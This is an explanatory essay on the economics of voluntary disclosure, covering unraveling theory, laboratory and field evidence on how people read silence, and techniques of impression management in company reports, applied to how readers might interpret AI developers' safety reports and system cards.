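A palter works on someone who assumes the best about what was left unsaid, as the students selling land did when they heard that the buyer's firm had "only ever" built houses. Economic theory starts from readers who assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed verifiable disclosure, in which a sender may withhold information but cannot falsify what it shows. Both concluded that sceptical readers would force every sender except the worst to disclose. Economists call this argument unraveling. If it held for safety reports, no developer could gain by leaving out a bad result.

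### Working through the argument

Suppose a developer's score on a safety test is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. The developer knows its score and can publish it or say nothing, but cannot change it. Customers pay more the higher they think the score is. If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect the average, 50, and a developer with 75 or 100 would earn more by publishing. Once those developers publish, customers expect a lower score from the silent ones, so a developer with 50 has a reason to publish too.

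| Scores still silent | What customers expect from silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

A developer with 0 gets the same result whether it discloses or stays silent. These steps don't have to happen one after another, because customers and developers can both work them out in advance. VoxEU gives the example of restaurant hygiene grades. Restaurants with an A will display it, so restaurants with a B will want to display theirs too, so that diners don't assume they have a C or worse.

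If senders of different quality all stay silent, readers can't tell them apart, so they expect each to be average for the group. But the best sender in the group is better than average and would gain by publishing. A silent group of mixed quality therefore can't last, and readers who see silence can conclude that the sender is of the lowest quality.

The argument also covers statements that are true but incomplete. Grossman imagines a seller whose box could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says "There are at least six apples in the box", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Similarly, if the child who ate the whole cake said only that he'd had dessert, parents who reasoned this way would assume he had eaten as much as he could have without making that statement a lie.

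Readers who assume the worst about anything left unsaid defeat paltering by ignoring implicature altogether, but doing this in ordinary conversation would be exhausting. A passer-by who told a driver about a garage round the corner would also have to say that it was open and had petrol, or the driver would assume that it was closed and had none. Full scepticism makes more sense for a document that somebody had months to write.

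Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where sellers compete. He was more struck that it also held for a monopolist selling to strangers who would never buy again, since that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Buyers only need to ask who would profit from saying so little, even if they have no experience of how honest sellers behave.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data and a buyer decides how much to buy. If the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman says, the salesman may as well say nothing useful, and then neither has a reason to change. Milgrom excludes this outcome because a buyer who did receive precise, relevant information would be foolish to ignore it.

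### What the argument assumes

The conclusion depends on some demanding conditions:

- The sender can't lie, usually because readers can check whatever it publishes at little or no cost.
- Readers know that the sender has the result, and they know enough to notice that it is missing.
- Publishing costs the sender nothing.
- Readers draw the sceptical conclusion, and senders expect them to.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better, and the sender wants to look as good as possible today.
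- The results exist whether the sender wants them or not, and readers can take in all of them.

Safety reports don't easily meet the first condition, because outsiders can't repeat many of the tests. Grossman suggests warranties for such cases. Suppose an AI assistant is worth $1,000 to a customer if it works and $300 if it leaks her email. If the seller promises to pay her $700 after a leak, she is equally well off either way, so she doesn't need to know how often leaks happen. The promise costs the seller an average of $7 per customer if 1% suffer leaks and $210 if 30% do. In Grossman's model, buyers infer that a seller who offers less than full cover is trying to mislead them, so even a seller with a poor product has to offer full cover.

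He was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more, and remarked that he could buy theft insurance but not from the company selling the burglar alarm. One problem with warranties is that customers may become careless once somebody else is paying. A bigger problem for the most serious risks in a system card is that a developer can't compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them or bankrupts the developer.

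Grossman also saw that buyers might not know what is missing. If only a few facts matter, a buyer can ask for them and draw conclusions from a refusal. But a house can have so many possible defects that the buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". He thought a law requiring sellers to disclose known defects might help in that case, though a broad law could also overwhelm buyers with irrelevant disclosures. A newcomer reading a system card is more like the house buyer than like a buyer who knows which few facts to ask for.

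Audiences may also disagree about which results are better. A high score on a test of hacking ability may please investors and alarm regulators. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a 1990 paper by Wagenhofer in which another party, such as a potential competitor, may harm the company if its news is too good. In some of the outcomes Wagenhofer found, the company publishes only middling results. A missing capability score could then mean that the model did very badly or very well.

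Senders also care about the long-term effects of what they disclose. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. A developer that reports an embarrassing result may have the same motives, but its readers are still better informed.

The next few sections relax the conditions one at a time. Quality is now equally likely to take any value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If everyone below some cutoff *T* stays silent, the average quality of the silent is *T*/2. The cutoff is the quality at which a sender does equally well by publishing or staying silent. With every condition in place, a sender at the cutoff earns *T* by publishing and *T*/2 by staying silent. These are equal only if *T* is 0, so unraveling is complete.

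### When there may be no evidence

Managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts even though releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why. In Smith's account of the model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

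Let *q* be the probability that a sender has evidence. The silent group contains all the senders without evidence, who make up a proportion 1 − *q* of the total and have an average quality of 0.5. It also contains those whose evidence is below the cutoff, who make up *qT* and have an average quality of *T*/2. The average quality of the whole silent group is therefore:

[(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *qT* × *T*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qT*]

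At the cutoff, this equals *T*. Multiplying out gives *qT*² + 2(1 − *q*)*T* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to:

*T* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *q*)]

If half of senders have evidence, those who have it publish results above about 0.41. If 90% have it, the threshold falls to about 0.24. Even when 99% have it, those with results in the bottom 9% stay silent, so a small doubt about whether a result exists lets senders hide a fair number of bad ones.

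The formula also implies that about 29% of silent senders are hiding something when half of all senders have evidence, and about 68% when 90% have it. Silence about a test that nearly every developer runs should therefore worry readers more than silence about an unusual one.

A good reputation doesn't make hiding less likely in this model. Smith shows that if quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on its average or spread. Readers expect more from a company with a history of good products, so it may hide a result that would look respectable from another company.

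In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. A manager may then reveal information showing that things aren't as bad as investors fear, which suggests that the manager had it all along.

Suppose half of developers have evidence and one of them is withholding a result of 0.3, which is below the cutoff of 0.41. An outside researcher then proves that the product's quality is no higher than 0.4. The same calculation on the range from 0 to 0.4 gives a cutoff of about 0.17, so the developer now gains by publishing its 0.3. Readers should check the date of the test when a developer answers criticism with a result it has never mentioned, because the developer might have run the test in response to the criticism, in which case it wasn't hiding anything.

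### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost to disclosure, such as the work of producing and checking the information or the benefit it gives competitors. A sender whose quality is exactly at the cutoff *T* earns *T* minus the cost *c* by publishing, and *T*/2 by staying silent. Setting these equal gives *T* = 2*c*. If the cost is 0.1, senders with quality above 0.2 publish, and readers expect a quality of 0.1 from those who stay silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes and readers learn nothing from silence.

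Senders as a group lose by this. At a cost of 0.1, 80% of them publish, so the average sender spends 0.08 and is left with 0.42. They would have averaged 0.5 if they could all have committed to silence. Smith makes this point about companies, and adds that disclosure may still benefit society if other people can use what the company reveals. Other people can often use safety results, which is one reason not to leave the decision to disclose entirely to the developer.

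The quality of the evidence matters as well as its cost. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports that Verrecchia showed in later work that senders disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it damages them more. By that reasoning, silence about a rough internal trial damages a developer less than silence about a large, careful test that readers know it ran.

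*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a 2011 argument by Grubb that a company may withhold even a favourable result because publishing it would make silence harder to explain next time. A developer that includes a new test in one system card might reasonably worry that readers will look for it in the next one.

### When some readers take silence as average

Some readers might also fail to be suspicious of silence. Suppose a share *n* of readers believe that a silent sender is average, at 0.5. The others realize that only senders below *T* stay silent, so they expect *T*/2. If a sender's income depends on the average of its readers' beliefs, a silent sender earns 0.5*n* + (1 − *n*)*T*/2. Setting this equal to *T* gives *T* = *n*/(1 + *n*).

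If a tenth of readers are naive, senders publish only values above about 0.09. If half are naive, the cutoff is about 0.33, and if all are, it is 0.5. Jin and colleagues used a similar mixture of naive and correct beliefs to explain the guesses people made in their laboratory experiments.

Naive readers end up with false beliefs. When half of readers are naive, those readers expect a silent sender's quality to be 0.5, but silent senders average about 0.17. Sceptical readers are right on average, but they lose information too. They can't tell whether a particular silent sender is at 0.05 or 0.30, because the naive readers make it profitable for both to stay silent.

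The cutoff also depends on whose opinion the developer cares about. Suppose 90% of a launch post's readers are naive, but only 10% of the system card's readers are. A developer that treated the two groups as separate audiences would leave results below 0.47 out of the post and only those below 0.09 out of the card. It could then truthfully tell critics of the post that it had published the bad results.

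### Choosing which results to show

A developer usually has many results and limited space. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data. He finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable results and the buyer assumes that no withheld result is better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a developer runs five unrelated tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 1, and its launch post reports only the best two, 0.9 and 0.8. A careless reader may assume that all five averaged 0.85. A reader who knows there were five tests will assume that the three missing scores fall between 0 and 0.8 and average 0.4, which brings the average of all five to 0.58. The selective reporting doesn't mislead this reader, although she still can't tell whether one of the missing scores was a disaster.

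She does need to know how many tests the developer ran. If scores are pure luck, the best of *N* tests averages *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.5 for a single test and about 0.95 for the best of 20. A score of 0.95 is therefore good news if the developer ran one test, but it is about what luck alone would produce if the developer ran 20 and reported the best. Milgrom's basic argument assumes that the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying sellers whose number of results is uncertain, but doesn't do so himself. Readers of a launch post often face such a seller, because the published results don't reveal how many others there were.

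### Choosing whether to run the test

The argument so far assumes that chance determines whether the evidence exists, but a developer can often decide whether to create it. Jin and colleagues, citing a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite, note that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

Suppose a developer doesn't know its product's quality and could find out with a test costing 0.2. Customers can't see whether it has run the test, and the developer can't prove that it hasn't. If customers assume that nobody tests, they expect 0.5 from a silent developer. A developer that tests will publish a result above 0.5 and hide anything lower. It earns an average of 0.75 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which comes to 0.625, or 0.425 after paying for the test. A developer that doesn't test earns 0.5, so testing isn't worth the cost.

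If customers instead assume that every developer has tested, silence is worth 0. The developer then earns an average of 0.5 by testing and publishing, or 0.3 after costs, so it tests. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends only on how customers treat silence. If they forgive it, the developer may never run the tests that would produce the evidence.

A rule that developers must publish every test result can make this worse if it doesn't also require them to test. Customers would then know that a law-abiding developer that stayed silent hadn't tested, so they would expect 0.5 from it. A developer that tested would have to publish even an awful result, and it would also average 0.5, minus the cost of the test.

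A developer can truthfully say "we have no evidence that our model can help someone make a poison" without having looked for any. The statement describes what evidence the developer has, but most readers will take it as information about the model because they assume the developer looked. How much it should reassure them depends on how thorough the search was.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has this ability, and suppose tests for it never give false alarms. If a thorough test that would detect the ability nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If a weak test that would detect it only one time in five finds nothing, the chance falls to about 44%. With no test, it stays at 50%. The developer could use the same true sentence in all three cases.

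The sentence is a palter if the developer skipped the test for fear of bad news and now wants to reassure people. Whatever the motive, a reader should ask what the developer did to look for evidence and how likely that was to find any.

### When the reason for silence is innocent

A developer may leave out a result because publishing it would be dangerous. Suppose its true score is 0.7, but describing the test would teach attackers a method that still works on other products. Readers see only that the result is missing. The table shows what they would expect under each set of assumptions.

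| Assumption | Quality that readers expect | How they explain the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Full unraveling | 0 | Only the worst developer would say nothing |
| 90% of developers have a result they can publish | 0.24 | It probably has a bad result |
| 50% of developers have a result they can publish | 0.41 | It probably has nothing it can publish |
| Publishing costs 0.1 | 0.1 | A score above 0.2 would have been worth the cost |
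| Half of readers are naive | 0.33 on average | Naive readers think nothing of it, while the others suspect a low score |
| The developer shows its two best scores out of five, 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.4 for a missing score | The score wasn't good enough to include |
| Testing costs 0.2 and nobody can see who tested | 0 or 0.5 | It is hiding the worst result, or it never tested |

Readers underestimate this developer in every row. But an innocent reason for silence doesn't mean that the missing result was good. If another developer had an equally innocent reason and a true score of 0.05, readers would overestimate it in every row where silence is worth more than 0.

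Dye's model fits a security hazard best. Smith points out that it also applies to managers who have information but can't credibly convey it. A developer that can't safely publish its result is in much the same position. If the hazard were unrelated to the score, and readers could confirm that it was real, they should go back to expecting 0.5.

But the hazard of publishing a result often depends on the score, because a successful attack may give criminals a method to copy, while a failed one gives them little. "We withheld this for security reasons" can therefore be honest and still be bad news about the product. A developer with something embarrassing to hide can easily say the same thing, so the explanation is much more credible if an outsider has seen the result. Developers can sometimes publish the score and withhold the method, although in some cases attackers could use even the score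 to choose a target.

In slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu notes that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, which would lower the cutoff. If a repair to the affected products cuts the cost from 0.1 to 0.01, the cutoff drops from 0.2 to 0.02. A developer that kept quiet only because of the hazard then has little reason not to publish, so if it stays silent for another year, readers have better grounds to suspect that the result itself is bad.

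## What people actually infer from missing information

The unraveling argument depends on readers assuming the worst of a silent sender, but most people in experiments are more generous. Jin and colleagues removed the innocent reasons for silence by building a game in which the sender always had the information, could reveal it for free and could not falsify it. Receivers still thought too well of senders who said nothing.

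### A game with a hidden number

The main experiment had 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired them at random and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. All five numbers were equally likely, and both players knew this. The sender could report the number or skip, and the receiver then guessed it to the nearest half. (The figures here come from the paper's 2018 revision. Jin and colleagues published the final version in 2021, with the same main conclusions.)

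Receivers earned 110 points for an exact guess, 90 if they were off by one and 57 if they were off by two. Senders' earnings depended only on how high the receiver guessed. They earned 110 points for a guess of 5 and 57 for a guess of 3, but lost 29 for a guess of 1. In most sessions, 200 points were worth a dollar.

In theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. The researchers ran three versions. In two, players got no feedback after a round. In the third, they saw the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

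| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

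Senders disclosed good news almost as the theory predicts. But without feedback, senders hid more than half of their 2s, and receivers guessed about half a point too high when senders stayed silent. The result doesn't seem limited to Harvard. When Jin and colleagues ran the second version with 212 people at New York University, the average guess was 2.08 and the true average was 1.63.

These receivers were only partly naive. Someone who thought that silence meant nothing would have guessed 3, so an average guess of 2.24 is about 60% of the way from the naive answer to the correct one. The error cost receivers roughly a tenth of the most they could have expected to earn in those rounds. But the average may describe few people. When the researchers estimated each receiver's naivety from their guesses, they found that most either read silence about correctly or hardly took it into account.

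Senders in fixed roles expected silence to produce an average guess of 2.27, close to the actual average of 2.24. A sender with a 1 therefore had a lot to gain by staying silent. A sender with a 2 had little to gain either way, because receivers without feedback guessed about 2.2 whether they saw the 2 or saw nothing. This may be why senders with a 2 split so evenly between disclosing it and staying silent.

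Jin and colleagues also tested other explanations. Receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings when the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the reason. Sympathy for senders, who lost money on a low guess, doesn't fit either, because in a small follow-up at New York University guesses didn't fall when there was no human sender. Caution about risk should have raised a sensible guess only slightly, from about 1.62 to 1.67 in the researchers' example.

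### Overlooking a gap and misreading it

The instructions for this game explained that a blank message area meant the sender had chosen not to report, so receivers could hardly miss the omission. But they drew too weak a conclusion from it.

To reach that conclusion, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* explains, a receiver has to imagine the different facts a sender might have had and what the sender would have done with each. Take 500 senders in the first version of the game, 100 with each number. Going by the reporting rates, about 89 of those with a 1 would stay silent, along with 58 of those with a 2, 18 of those with a 3 and 9 of those with a 4 or 5. The average number among these 174 silent senders is about 1.7. Few people will do that calculation in their heads, and receivers also misjudged the reporting rates. They believed that senders reported only 27% of 2s, when the true rate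 was 42%, so they overestimated how many silent senders had a 2.

Outside the laboratory, readers often don't notice that a result is missing, because no blank space marks where it would have been. Psychologists call this omission neglect. Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu, who have studied it in consumers, describe people forming confident opinions of a product from whatever attributes they read about. A shopper who learns that a camera is light and takes sharp pictures may never wonder about the battery. People are more likely to notice the gap if they know that type of product well or see the product next to a rival with a fuller description.

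Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) suggests that people can overlook missing evidence even when they know the rule that filters it. His participants had to estimate an average but saw only the numbers that agreed with an earlier piece of evidence. A substantial fraction averaged the numbers they saw. Prompting them to think about the unseen numbers reduced the error, as did making the calculation easier. Enke concludes that many participants never thought of the unseen numbers. A reader makes the same error by taking the average of a developer's best two scores out of five as the average of all five.

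The two failures need different remedies. A list of the tests a system card ought to contain would help someone who overlooks gaps, but it would do much less for someone who notices a test is missing and assumes the result was probably fine.

### Films without reviews

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but they sometimes withhold a bad one. If the unraveling argument held, this would fool nobody. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that, among 1,303 widely released films, withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more US box office revenue.

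Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) show in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* that the studios were hiding poor films. Critics later gave the withheld films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67. Audiences seem to have been disappointed too, since fans on the Internet Movie Database rated withheld films about half a point lower, out of ten, than films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance. Brown and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to people who went because there were no reviews, and who would have stayed at home had they known how bad the film was.

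The revenue figures are weaker evidence than the laboratory results because studios choose which films to withhold. Something else about those films might have drawn the crowds, such as a trailer much better than the film. If so, withheld films should have earned the most when they were heavily advertised, but they earned less. Brown and colleagues also compared films that were about equally likely to be withheld and found a larger difference in revenue, 35% to 55%, though they still warn against reading it as cause and effect. The difference comes mostly from 2006 to 2009. In the six years before that, when studios withheld few films, it was small enough to be due to chance.

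We also can't tell from box office figures which of the two failures occurred. Some filmgoers may have noticed the lack of reviews and thought little of it, while others probably never noticed. Brown and colleagues suspect that many filmgoers don't know whether critics have seen a film.

Studios withheld about 6% of the films in the sample before 2006 and about 18% afterwards. Brown and colleagues think studios were quicker to learn how trusting audiences were than audiences were to become suspicious, although they allow for other explanations. If they are right, unraveling ran backwards, with senders disclosing less as they gained experience.

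### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

Nutrition labels were voluntary on most American food products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket scanner data to measure the effect on sales of salad dressing. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the fattier ones didn't. After labels became compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales.

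The unraveling argument partly holds here. The makers of the lowest-fat dressings all labelled them without any law requiring it, so a shopper who wanted a low-fat dressing only had to pick one with a label. But disclosure stopped partway, and the dressings without labels still varied widely in fat. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, they could not have learned anything worse from a label.

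The drop in sales doesn't prove that shoppers were naive. Suppose unlabelled dressings contain between 6 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly expect 12 on average. The dressing with 18 grams will lose customers when the law forces its maker to print the number, even though shoppers were right about unlabelled dressings in general. Evidence of naivety would have to show that shoppers underestimated the fat in unlabelled dressings as a group. The drop does show that the worst products had kept customers by not disclosing their fat content.

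Restaurants also tend to keep quiet about poor hygiene. Jin and colleagues note that many didn't post their grades until a law required it. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. In their 2003 paper, they found that inspection scores rose and diners became more responsive to differences in hygiene. This is less direct evidence of how diners interpret a window without a card, but if they had already assumed the worst about restaurants that kept quiet, they would have learned less from the cards.

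### What makes people more sceptical

In Jin and colleagues' game, feedback nearly stopped receivers from overestimating silent senders' numbers. Receivers who learned the truth after every guess overestimated these numbers by an average of 0.30 in the first 15 rounds and 0.03 in the last 15. Those who had just learned that they guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Senders responded by hiding less, and in the last five rounds they reported two-thirds of their 2s, though this is based on only 36 cases.

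Practice without feedback helped much less. Receivers in fixed roles overestimated silent senders' numbers by 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.59 in the last 15. More surprisingly, when roles changed at random but players got no feedback, people who had hidden their own low numbers as senders still overestimated the numbers of other silent senders.

General information about how senders behave may not help either. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed players in the changing-role sessions how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. An earlier account of this research on VoxEU described such information as effective and recommended it as a realistic policy, but the 2018 revision found no significant difference. The average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17 among players who had received no feedback, and from 1.43 to 1.61 among those who had.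 Each average comes from between a few dozen and about a hundred guesses, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit. But if exact reporting rates have no obvious effect on people with money at stake, a general warning that companies leave things out probably won't do much.

Markets can unravel towards full disclosure when conditions are favourable. Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which sellers decided whether to reveal an item's quality before buyers bid. The price and quality of unrevealed items both fell, much as the theory predicts. A 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz also moved towards full disclosure. Competition between buyers might make a difference, but Jin and colleagues point out that auctions introduce their own biases, which makes it hard to tell how well any individual buyer understood what a seller's silence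 implied.

The film data support the same conclusion. The extra revenue for withheld films was smaller in Mexico, where they usually opened later and American reviews were already available. Filmgoers there could learn about the films from those reviews, so the smaller effect doesn't imply that they were better at interpreting a lack of reviews.

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work best for products whose faults buyers quickly discover. Someone who finds that a cereal isn't crunchy can remember next time that the box didn't say it was. The fat in a salad dressing or the state of a restaurant's kitchen is much harder to discover, even after years as a customer. What people learn from one product may also not help them judge another. In a 2018 experiment by Li and Schipper, people had trouble applying what they had learned in one disclosure game to another with a different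 number of possible values.

This evidence concerns complete silence, but a company that palters says something. Jin and colleagues mention a 2011 experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters that is closer to paltering. Senders could give vague messages, and those with middling information sometimes did. Receivers failed to draw the right conclusions from vagueness, as they did from silence.

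### Which readers of a safety report these people resemble

None of these experiments used safety reports, so matching their subjects with the readers of a system card is an inference.

Someone who reads only a launch post is probably most like a filmgoer who doesn't know that the studio didn't show the film to critics before its release. She may be as capable of suspicion as anyone else, but she sees a few good results and has no list of the tests the developer might have run, so nothing prompts her to suspect that something is missing. If she reads one such post every few months and never learns what the last one left out, she has no chance to get better at noticing omissions.

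A hospital's buyer who checks the full card against a list of expected tests is more like a receiver without feedback. He will notice that the developer reports no results for, say, malicious instructions hidden in attachments. Going by the laboratory averages, he will mark the product down, but by too little. The averages may not predict how any one buyer reacts, though, since most receivers were close to one extreme or the other. One hospital might cancel the purchase over a gap that an equally diligent hospital ignores.

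Specialists who read every card, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, come closest to the receivers who got feedback. They can compare each card with the developer's previous one and with other companies' cards, which makes gaps easier to spot. But their feedback is still much worse than in the game, where receivers learned the hidden number after every round. A specialist might never learn of a withheld result, or might learn of it from an outside tester or a leak a year later, when the developer may be running different tests. Such readers may have become more suspicious without becoming as accurate as receivers were by round 45.

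People who work for rival developers know which tests exist and why a company might not want to mention one, so they should be good at noticing gaps. They may still misinterpret those gaps, since playing the sender helped so little in the game.

Developers probably get better feedback than most of their readers. After each launch, they can see whether customers, journalists or regulators asked about a missing result. If nobody did, they learn something about what they can leave out next time, much as the film studios seem to have done.

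The laboratory results could also make readers too suspicious. Every sender in Jin and colleagues' game had a number and could have shown it at no cost, whereas a developer may have an innocent reason for saying nothing. Some readers of a safety report can ask the developer whether it ran the test, while the receivers in the game could only guess.

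## How company reports make bad news harder to read

A company that has to disclose a bad result can still make it hard to find or understand. Enron opened its letter to shareholders for 2000, shortly before it collapsed, by calling the year "a success by any measure", and then used a different measure for each of its four businesses. It judged wholesale energy by the volume of deliveries, retail energy by the total value of contracts, broadband by the growth in transactions, and only the old pipeline business by its earnings. Readers had to look beyond this opening summary to find what the other three had earned. Enron's accounts were also fraudulent, which goes well beyond paltering, but a company with honest accounts could choose its measures in the same way.

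Merkl-Davies and Brennan (2007) quote the letter in *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives*, a review of research on how companies write about their results. Accounting researchers call it obfuscation when a company writes or arranges a report so that unfavourable information is harder to extract. Impression management is the broader practice of shaping how readers see a company through the wording, order, emphasis and graphics of its reports.

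### Seven ways to describe a bad year

Suppose a bakery chain opened 30 shops in a hurry. Twelve of them lost so much money that the chain closed them, which cost £5 million. Its profit fell from £10 million to £6 million, which was still more than the £5 million it had made two years earlier. The other new shops raised total sales by 4%, and higher butter prices added £500,000 to its costs. The table applies the seven techniques in Merkl-Davies and Brennan's review to these facts, and every statement in the right-hand column is true.

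| Technique | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-read prose | Profit fell this year, mainly because it was expensive to close shops that were losing money. | The reduction in profitability during the period principally reflects exceptional expenditure associated with the rationalisation of underperforming retail locations. |
| Persuasive wording | We closed 12 shops because we had opened too many. | Twelve shops were retired to sharpen the focus of the business. |
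| Positive themes | Sales rose 4%, but profit fell 40%. | Customers welcomed us to new neighbourhoods, and sales grew a healthy 4%. |
| Order and visual emphasis | "Profit falls 40%" in the headline | "Sales up 4%" in the headline, with the profit on page 9 |
| Favourable comparison | Profit was 40% lower than last year. | Profit was 20% higher than two years ago. |
| Choice of figure | Profit fell to £6 million. | Profit before closure costs rose 10% to £11 million. |
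| Credit and blame | We chose bad sites for 12 shops. | Our expansion lifted sales, while dearer butter held back profit. |

Some investors might prefer a sentence from the right-hand column. If the chain has finished closing shops, £11 million may be a better guide to next year's profit than £6 million. Merkl-Davies and Brennan describe two schools of research, one that treats such choices as impression management and another that treats them as extra information for investors. Most studies assume one view or the other, and Merkl-Davies and Brennan counted only eight that had effectively tested the two against each other.

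Merkl-Davies and Brennan find the evidence inconclusive for hard-to-read prose, persuasive wording and positive themes, but stronger for favourable comparisons, the choice of earnings figure, and how companies assign credit and blame. They suggest that managers focus most on earnings because they think investors watch earnings most closely. They also note that much of the stronger evidence comes from press releases, where impression management may be more likely than in annual reports.

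One study in the review, by Guillamon-Saorin, examined 172 press releases from British and Spanish companies. When a release compared an amount with another figure, such as last year's, the amount was good news 92% of the time (1,020 out of 1,109). Companies with mostly good news would produce a high percentage without any bias, but she also found that companies repeated and emphasised good news more than bad news, even after she allowed for their performance. Schrand and Walther studied 130 American companies and found that managers tended to choose whichever version of the previous period's earnings made growth look largest. Investors then used that benchmark to judge the new earnings.

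Companies can also publish "pro forma" earnings, which depart from the standard accounting rules, usually by leaving some costs out. Defenders usually say that removing one-off items shows which earnings are likely to last. Johnson and Schwartz looked at 433 companies and found that the adjustments mostly raised earnings and often went beyond one-off items. The official earnings of companies that published pro forma figures were also no less likely to last than those of other companies, so these companies had no obvious extra need to adjust them.

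Clatworthy and Jones read 100 British chairmen's reports and found that managers credited good results to the company and blamed bad ones on circumstances, whether performance was improving or declining. In an experiment with 124 analysts, Barton and Mercer found that a plausible excuse for a bad result raised the analysts' forecasts, while an implausible one led to lower forecasts than no excuse at all. Another study found that companies that took the blame for bad events had higher share prices a year later. Investors may have rewarded their candour, or companies may admit faults more readily when they know how to fix them.

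The order of a report also matters. Baird and Zelin gave 92 business students a president's letter, invented for the study, that contained good and bad news, and the students gave more weight to whatever they read first. Readers may therefore give less weight to a result that first appears on page 185.

Most of these studies compare words with results and can't show what the writers intended. Two looked for intent by checking whether managers sold their own shares after a flattering letter, and found that they tended to. Merkl-Davies and Brennan conclude that the flattery was deliberate. The sales are better evidence of intent than the wording, but they aren't conclusive, since a manager might sincerely think the company is doing well and also think its shares are overpriced.

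### Graphs that exaggerate

A graph can mislead even if every number on it is right. Suppose the bakery's sales rise from £100 million to £104 million, and it draws them as two bars on an axis that starts at £98 million. The first bar is two units high and the second is six, so the second is 200% taller, although sales rose by only 4%. Dividing the percentage change on the page by the percentage change in the data gives 50. The statistician Edward Tufte called this ratio the "lie factor", and an honest bar chart has a lie factor of 1. Readers can easily calculate it if the company prints its figures beside the bars.

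A company can also choose whether to include a graph at all. Merkl-Davies and Brennan's review includes a study by Cassar of Australian annual reports, which found that companies were more likely to graph their share price if their shares had done well. Of the companies that plotted a comparison alongside their share price, 87% had beaten it, both because of this and because they chose what to plot. If each graph was accurately drawn, its lie factor would show no distortion, but an investor who flicked through a pile of the reports would still get the impression that nearly every company beats the market.

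### The Fog index

Researchers can read a few dozen reports themselves, but they need a program to get through thousands. The most popular measure of difficult prose is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score is supposed to be the number of years of education a reader of average intelligence needs to understand the text on first reading. On the usual scale, 8 to 10 is "childish", 12 to 14 is ideal, 14 to 18 is difficult and 18 or more is unreadable.

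The bakery's plain sentence about closing shops has 16 words, and only "expensive" has three syllables. One word in 16 is 6.25%, so the score is 0.4 × (16 + 6.25), or 8.9. The harder version has 19 words, and ten have three or more syllables: "reduction", "profitability", "period", "principally", "exceptional", "expenditure", "associated", "rationalisation", "underperforming" and "locations". That is about 53%, so the score is just under 29. The two sentences are nearly the same length, so almost all the difference in their scores comes from the long words.

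The formula ignores meaning. "We had a good year" scores 2.0 even when it hides a 40% fall in profit. Fog also cannot detect a weak baseline, a missing result or most palters, which often work best in short, clear sentences.

### Do companies write worse in bad years?

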